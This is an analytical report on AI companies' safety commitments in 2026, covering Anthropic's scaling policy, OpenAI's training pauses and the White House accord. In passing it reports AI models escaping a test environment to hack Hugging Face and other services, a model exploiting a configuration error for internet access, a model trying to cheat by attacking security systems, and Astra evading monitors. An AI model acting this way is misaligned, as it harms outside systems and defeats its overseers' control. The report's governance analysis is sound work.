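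The second promise also becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be only 33%. A single company's refusal to publish its safety evidence could release Anthropic from the promise.

Both promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has changed twice since the rewrite. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Version 3.4 adds that the second test is not met if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

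Anthropic gives an example in which better hardware and methods normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If a chip shortage would have cut the yearly improvement to threefold, but AI researchers restored it to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace relative to progress without it, since two years of threefold improvement also make ninefold. The threshold would still not be crossed on this test. Anthropic reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. That may be right, but outsiders would have great difficulty checking an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

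One of the triggers may already have been met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its shares began trading. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the first two promises in Appendix A now depend only on Anthropic's view of its competitors.

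### Who can rewrite the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust therefore cannot directly veto changes, but it can influence them through the board. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats.

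The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The chief executive and the scaling officer normally approve a Risk Report themselves, but the board and the trust must both approve it if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already make the world dangerous. A determined trust could therefore stop the company from using its competitors' behaviour as an excuse.

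Whether the trust would do so is uncertain. Its first five members included the head of RAND and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an online discussion of the original arrangements, was surprised that everyone in a powerful role came from the network around one funder, Open Philanthropy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses the company's share prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

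The people the trust is supposed to restrain can also dissolve it. NPR reports that this would require all seven founders to agree and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The unanimity requirement is an obstacle, however, because any one founder could block the trust's dissolution.

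### What changed in the breach condition

The breach condition covers only breaking a promise, but Anthropic could also escape its promise by amending the policy. The condition therefore needs another term, r, the penalty for openly withdrawing a promise. A purely self-interested company keeps its promise if both p × k and r exceed g.

Suppose a company would gain 30 by going ahead without the promised safeguards, but would expect to lose 40 if it broke its policy to do so. It will not cheat. But if it would lose only 5 by changing the policy first, it will do that and come out 25 ahead. Better monitoring or a larger penalty for cheating would make no difference, because the company would not need to cheat.

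For Anthropic, the clearest change was in g. It could manage the ASL-3 safeguards, but it feared that the next levels would require it to stop while its competitors continued. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus Anthropic filed eight months after the rewrite shows that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The most demanding safety threshold therefore applies to the capability the company most wants to develop.

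The probability p that others would recognise a breach had probably fallen too. If Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, an outsider could hardly prove that it had. Since the rewrite, outsiders have had more information about the models' risks but fewer firm promises to compare it with. There is less evidence about k. The American government could have imposed the heaviest penalty, but it had shown little interest in making companies slow down.

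### Signs of a price

The size of r depends on whether employees, customers or investors punished Anthropic for the change. Some people who care about AI safety have turned against the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026. He spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a few days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

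These protests were mainly about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI. They might have happened even if Anthropic had kept its old policy, although that policy would have given the protesters a specific promise to hold the company to. A few departures are also weak evidence about a workforce of more than 5,000, and nobody can count the researchers who decided not to apply.

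Employees now have a strong financial reason not to object. Together they hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, and many would lose a great deal if a long delay reduced the share price.

There is no clear sign that customers left because of the change. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's huge growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but that was months after the rewrite, and he thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth. Many customers may never have heard of the pause promise. Others may have welcomed a policy that made interruptions to the company's products less likely.

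The share offering in November raised $81.3 billion, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Investors were willing to buy shares in a company that had dropped its best-known safety promise. But they were also buying a fast-growing business, and we can't observe what they would have paid if Anthropic had kept the promise. The offering therefore cannot show whether dropping the promise raised the price, lowered it or made no difference.

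On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. The delay was a substantial step, because six weeks would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead if its nearest rival was three months behind.

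Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. If investors welcome short delays, g may be smaller than Anthropic's leaders feared when they withdrew the promise. But there had been rumours all weekend, which the company had not confirmed, that it had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Investors may instead have taken the delay as a sign that its next model was exceptionally powerful.

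Amodei had told investors on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The promise is broad, and the company decides when it has kept it. In his reply to the announcement, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes does not. The November delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to slow down then, but it does not commit them to do so again.

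Amodei wants legislation to require any developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a waiting period on its own, but for only 14 days. The difference suggests how much further he thinks companies could go if all of them had to.

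## Two tests in 2026: OpenAI's risk threshold and Anthropic's limits on military use

After Anthropic withdrew its pause promise, OpenAI still had a rule requiring it to halt development if a model became dangerous enough. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected a model had reached that point and stopped some of its training. Six months earlier, Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use its models, and the government had punished it. These are two of the few cases in which an AI company has had to give something up to keep a safety commitment.

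### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

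| Rating | What the model can do in cybersecurity | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what would be good enough |

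The rule defines what starts a halt much more precisely than what ends one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It weighs all the available evidence, so a high score alone is not enough. The group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test a model or give an opinion, but it does not need their consent to go ahead.

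Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that does this work. OpenAI denies this.

### What happens if a rival is careless

OpenAI's framework has a competitor clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

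These conditions make the clause awkward to use, but the requirement to stay ahead of the rival is weak. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 20%, OpenAI could cut its rate to 30% and still be more careful than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI does not have to announce publicly that a rival's conduct has lowered the standard in this ordinary assessment.

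Google DeepMind's wording is broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company says that such measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. OpenAI promises safeguards but reserves a right to lower them under stated conditions. Google DeepMind's reservation applies to the whole framework, and the company does not list what it must prove or announce before relying on it, so a departure would be harder to call a breach.

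The rest of Google DeepMind's framework has become more detailed. In September 2025, the company sharpened its definitions of critical capabilities and described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, and in April 2026 it added another set of capability levels to track. These changes make the company's thinking easier to follow, but they do not by themselves narrow the reservation about rivals.

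### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

The pauses began after an accident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon resumed a more limited form of this work.

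OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

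OpenAI raised a second concern on 7 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical for cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the July hack. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but let other Astra work continue. On 18 August, much of the paused work was still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run.

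OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it first stated firmly that Astra was Critical. Both the restart date and that statement appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. OpenAI had held the run back while it only suspected that Astra was Critical. The delayed runs were for future versions of Astra, not the one it was about to release. OpenAI did not say when the hold began, but described it as longer than the two-week pause.

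Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports both the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run. But Axios and Fortune attribute these facts to OpenAI, so the evidence that training stopped still comes from the company.

### What let the training resume

OpenAI isolated its training environments more tightly, cut more of them off from the internet and widened its monitoring. Automated monitors now look for signs that a model is trying to break into something or defeat a safeguard. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

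This alert rule is closer to an automatic tripwire than the Critical threshold is, because uncertainty leads to a stop. The decision to restart the large run had no such default. OpenAI set the new requirements and decided when it had met them.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first raising the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI had some good evidence for its safeguards. In one evaluation, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

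Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

The new controls soon proved incomplete. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so it began about three weeks after the large run had restarted. OpenAI's *Securing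 our frontier model training environment* explains that the company then moved to offline training environments and set its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. It could answer that it had not yet rated the model Critical in August, or that it had specified the safeguards by setting stricter security requirements. A critic could reply that OpenAI had not written a Critical standard into the framework, as it had said it expected to, and was still planning the revision on 18 August. Because the wording allows both readings, an outsider would struggle to prove a breach, so p, the chance that others recognise one, was low.

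The framework still seems to have had some effect. It gave OpenAI a category for what it had found, and the company announced the finding within a day and stopped work that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause when it announced the pauses. But it attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face hack, and because its models had just broken into other people's systems, it had strong reasons to stop and fix its security even without a framework.

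The known costs and delays were moderate. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research", while work on customer products continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. These events are fair evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of several weeks after a serious accident, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for six months because of a test result when a rival was about to overtake it.

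### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's test involved a promise not to provide a service. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic supported most military uses of Claude, including intelligence work, but its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

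On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. The Pentagon threatened that if he refused, it would either end the contract and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel its cooperation. Amodei refused publicly two days later. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI, which could assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data that the government may buy without a warrant. He also pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied that it was a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to it.

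On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice in March was narrower, covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Even so, Anthropic told the courts that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

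### Should a supplier set military policy?

The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct illegal surveillance or use weapons without human oversight. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily hold a company's chief executive to account for a military decision. A commander also cannot stop during an operation to negotiate with a supplier over what a contract means. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might interfere with its own models if it disapproved of how the military was using them.

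This is a good argument for buying from another company, but a much weaker one for the designation, which was meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Companies routinely decline to sell particular services, and the military can still build its own or find another seller. The argument also depends on the law being adequate, which was part of what Anthropic disputed.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and observed that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic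 would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the government's control over military technology during an active conflict. After these rulings Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other federal agencies. Both rulings were interim and left open whether the government had acted lawfully.

### Comparing the two tests

| | OpenAI's Critical threshold | Anthropic's military limits |
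|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the line | A detailed definition of the dangerous ability, but no published standard for the safeguards | Two named uses, although people can disagree about what counts as mass surveillance |
| Who could see it crossed | Mainly OpenAI's own staff | Anyone could follow the contract dispute, but few could see how the military used Claude on classified networks |
| Cost of keeping it | Weeks of delay and more computing for monitoring | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly billions in other revenue |
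| Gains for rivals | No clear gain during a delay of a few weeks | OpenAI announced a classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours |

OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law to set the limits, an approach Anthropic had considered inadequate. OpenAI strengthened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after criticism.

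The contract was small for Anthropic. The company had reported in February that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so even the full $200 million was less than 1.5% of a year's sales. The threatened sanction mattered far more, and it raised g, the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose the contract was worth 2 to Anthropic, and a blacklisting would mean a loss of 20 but had only a 50% chance of being upheld in court. Giving in would then be worth 12 (2 + 0.5 × 20), six times the value of the contract alone.

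Anthropic also recovered some of what it lost. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The refusal was therefore partly a reducible cost. Anthropic could not have been sure of this support in advance, but it knew that its own staff cared about the issue.

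### What the refusal reveals about other promises

Anthropic's rewritten safety policy took effect on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. Within one week, the company dropped its promise to pause but kept its limits on military use, at considerable expense.

Competition alone does not explain the difference. Anthropic had argued that pausing would achieve little if its rivals carried on, and refusing the Pentagon would also achieve little because other suppliers were ready. But Anthropic could refuse one customer and keep building better models, whereas after a long pause it might no longer have been among the leading developers. The company may also have cared more about not taking part in surveillance itself than about whether surveillance took place. That motive applies less well to a pause, which is meant to reduce a danger to everyone.

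An observer can still learn something about one promise from whether Anthropic keeps the other. Suppose that before the dispute, an observer gave Anthropic a 40% chance of keeping both promises under pressure, a 30% chance of keeping only the military limits, a 10% chance of keeping only a pause promise, and a 20% chance of keeping neither. The observer's overall estimate is then 70% for the military limits and 50% for a pause promise. Once Anthropic has kept the military limits, only the first two possibilities remain, and the estimate for a pause promise rises to 40/70, or 57%, an increase of only seven points even though keeping the limits required a large sacrifice.

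The estimate would move further if the observer thought the same motive lay behind both promises. If the only possibilities were a company that keeps every promise and one that keeps none, a single costly refusal would show which kind the company was. Scholars of governments' reputations disagree about much the same issue, whether a government's different promises share a motive. For AI companies, the most informative precedent is a promise of the same kind, kept when the gain from breaking it was similar. For a promise to halt development, OpenAI's pauses are a closer precedent than Anthropic's refusal, although they were short and OpenAI decided when to end them.

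## Joint pledges by AI companies, from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 accord

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that pausing would achieve little if its competitors carried on. A joint pledge could address this problem, because each company gives up less by holding back if the others do too. AI companies made three prominent joint pledges between 2023 and 2026, but none included a penalty for breaking it.

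### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect their models' weights, and to reward people who report flaws. The other four commitments, which concerned public trust, covered ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

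The companies said they would follow the commitments immediately and keep doing so until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but they set no dates for particular steps. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, so a company behind the leaders could keep releasing new models that the commitments didn't cover. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

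Michigan Public (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the White House had no exact plan for holding companies to their commitments. Its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the administration would use every means it had, but it left office in January 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, though nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. The signatories included the main American developers, Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral AI from France. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those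 thresholds.

The duty to publish was easy to check because it had a deadline and produced a document. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks shortly before the Paris summit. The duty to stop was much harder to check because each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them. A company could also change what the Seoul pledge required of it by rewriting its framework, as Anthropic did in 2026. The pledge created no monitor or penalty to prevent this.

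### What companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and accepted only evidence published by the companies themselves by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

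The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had joined only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied more between promises than between companies.

| What companies promised | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
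| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information on risks with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies scored highest on promises that suited their business or hardly applied to them. Describing what a model can do, for example, also helps to sell it. The average score for identifying AI-made sound and images was 92.2%, but half of the companies developed no models that produced either, and many of them received credit anyway. The eight that did develop such models averaged 83.9%.

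Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be closer, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators, which limits the average to 20.8% at most.

A company can score zero just because it published nothing. Companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep some security arrangements secret. The scores are therefore a better guide to p, the chance that outsiders would recognise a breach, than to how often companies broke their promises. If a company has never described how it protects its weights, outsiders are unlikely to notice when it stops protecting them.

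Some scores may be too generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with a charity in that field, even though encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect. The commitment on research into societal risks also asked companies to "advance" privacy, without defining what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

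Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. The same selection problem complicates the evidence on treaties. The study does not estimate what the companies would have done without a pledge, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed their behaviour.

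In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The review may have been the AI Safety Index, released the same week by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. According to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, seven independent experts graded nine companies for the index. Anthropic ranked first and led in five of the six areas, but the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". Krishan reports that the index found companies had reversed bans on military use and changed their positions on other red lines. They also did very badly on existential safety, which means preventing AI from destroying humanity or permanently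 ruining its future.

The index grades companies against experts' standards as well as their own promises, so a low grade doesn't necessarily show that a company broke a promise. Reversing a ban doesn't necessarily show this either, if the company changed its policy before doing what the ban had prohibited.

### The call to "pace the frontier"

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

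Their employers' leaders took up the idea on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, arguing that companies must "pace the frontier" and warning that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. About an hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

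Amodei proposed that the companies, with help from democratic governments, coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. He also promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But the four leaders had not agreed on how much to slow down, when to start or how to verify compliance, so a company could endorse slowing down and continue almost exactly as before.

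The most concrete sacrifice announced around that time was OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. The decision may have reduced pressure from investors, but OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion in private funding later that month. Delaying a share sale also does not slow research.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal would look like an attempt to get rules that favoured them. His challenge would be a fair test if one company could reduce the danger by slowing down alone, but the employees, in their statement, and Amodei, in his essay, asked for coordination because they doubted that it could.

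### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for his AI business and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

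The text has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and ensures that models do not break into other systems.
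2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

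The accord calls for better controls but has no provision for slowing development, so a company can improve its controls while developing new models as fast as it likes. The accord's internal layers also depend on managers listening to their staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

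The accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force adopted a charter in October and met the six companies on 3 December to agree on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the results of that meeting.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | End of December 2026 |
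| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and examine whether it is complying | End of January 2027 |

These deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments. On 1 January anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be revealing. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, each company writes its own minimum standards, and the companies only aim to hold the board meeting. The companies will probably keep their promises, since hiring an auditor costs a large AI company very little. Keeping them in January would therefore be weak evidence of what a company would do if its auditor objected to a valuable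 model.

Anthropic acted alone when it delayed training in November, the clearest deliberate slowdown since September. OpenAI's pause in late September was a response to a security failure. Neither company made its delay conditional on what the others did, and neither obliged the others to follow.

### Mistrust and China

Many people who want oversight of AI do not trust the companies to design it. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes investors and officials who suspect that Anthropic's proposals would also benefit its business. The investor Gavin Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought the rules would help Anthropic in the long run. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead.

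Whether regulation would protect large AI companies from competition depends on the rules. Expensive tests that every developer must pass could protect them, because they can afford the tests more easily than smaller developers can. A pause that applied only to the most capable models would instead let smaller developers catch up. A leading company's support for such a pause is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support for general licensing.

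The critics also point to financial and personal ties between AI companies and the safety organisations that might assess them. Chinese companies make most of the best open models, which anyone can download and modify. Makers and users of open models worry that any attempt to include those companies in a slowdown could lead the American government to restrict models that American businesses rely on.

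Competition from China also limits how much American companies can slow down without losing their lead, as Amodei accepted in his essay. If they have a six-month lead and delay for eight months, Chinese developers could move two months ahead unless they slow down as well. Amodei wants agreements with China partly so that American companies can slow down more. The early response was discouraging. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". A Chinese company had signed the Seoul commitments, but all six companies in the 2026 accord are American.

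### Voluntary promises with real penalties

A mathematical model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by The Anh Han and three co-authors, supports voluntary pledges only if those who break them face sanctions. In the model, companies race for a large prize, and each can work carefully or cut corners. Cutting corners makes a company faster but risks a disaster that costs it the prize. The model is evolutionary, meaning that companies tend to copy whichever strategies are doing better.

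Suppose cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 50% risk of disaster. The prize is worth 1, and this example leaves out ordinary income and the direct cost of safety work, which the full model includes. Two careful companies can each expect 0.5. If only one is careless, it wins unless disaster strikes, and the model multiplies its return by 1.5 because it finishes sooner. It can therefore expect 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and its careful rival gets nothing. If both are careless, each can expect half of that, or 0.375.

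| What the company does | Its return if the rival is careful | Its return if the rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cuts corners | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Each company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were careful. If cutting corners gives a speed advantage of s, careless companies tend to spread when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), even though being careful would be safer and better overall. At s = 1.5, this range is 33% to 78%. Below it, companies would do better overall by going fast. Above it, cutting corners is so dangerous that careful companies tend to spread without help.

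In this example, a company gains 0.375 by cutting corners if its rival does too, and 0.25 if its rival is careful. A joint pledge that the rival keeps therefore reduces this gain, g, by a third. If others would recognise a breach half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5 to deter it, and 0.5 is the company's entire expected payoff from a race in which both are careful.

Han and his co-authors compare two ways to penalize companies. Punishing every company that takes risks can do harm when the danger is small, because it slows useful innovation. Their alternative lets companies choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and punishes only those that sign and then break it. They found that this led to good outcomes across the short races they studied, whether other companies or an institution imposed the penalties.

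This depends on someone noticing a breach and being willing to act on it. Each company may hope that another will take on the burden of punishing a rival. The model also assumes that a disaster falls on the company that caused it. A catastrophe involving AI could harm everyone, so real companies have less private reason to be careful, and leaving them free not to sign is more dangerous, than in the model.

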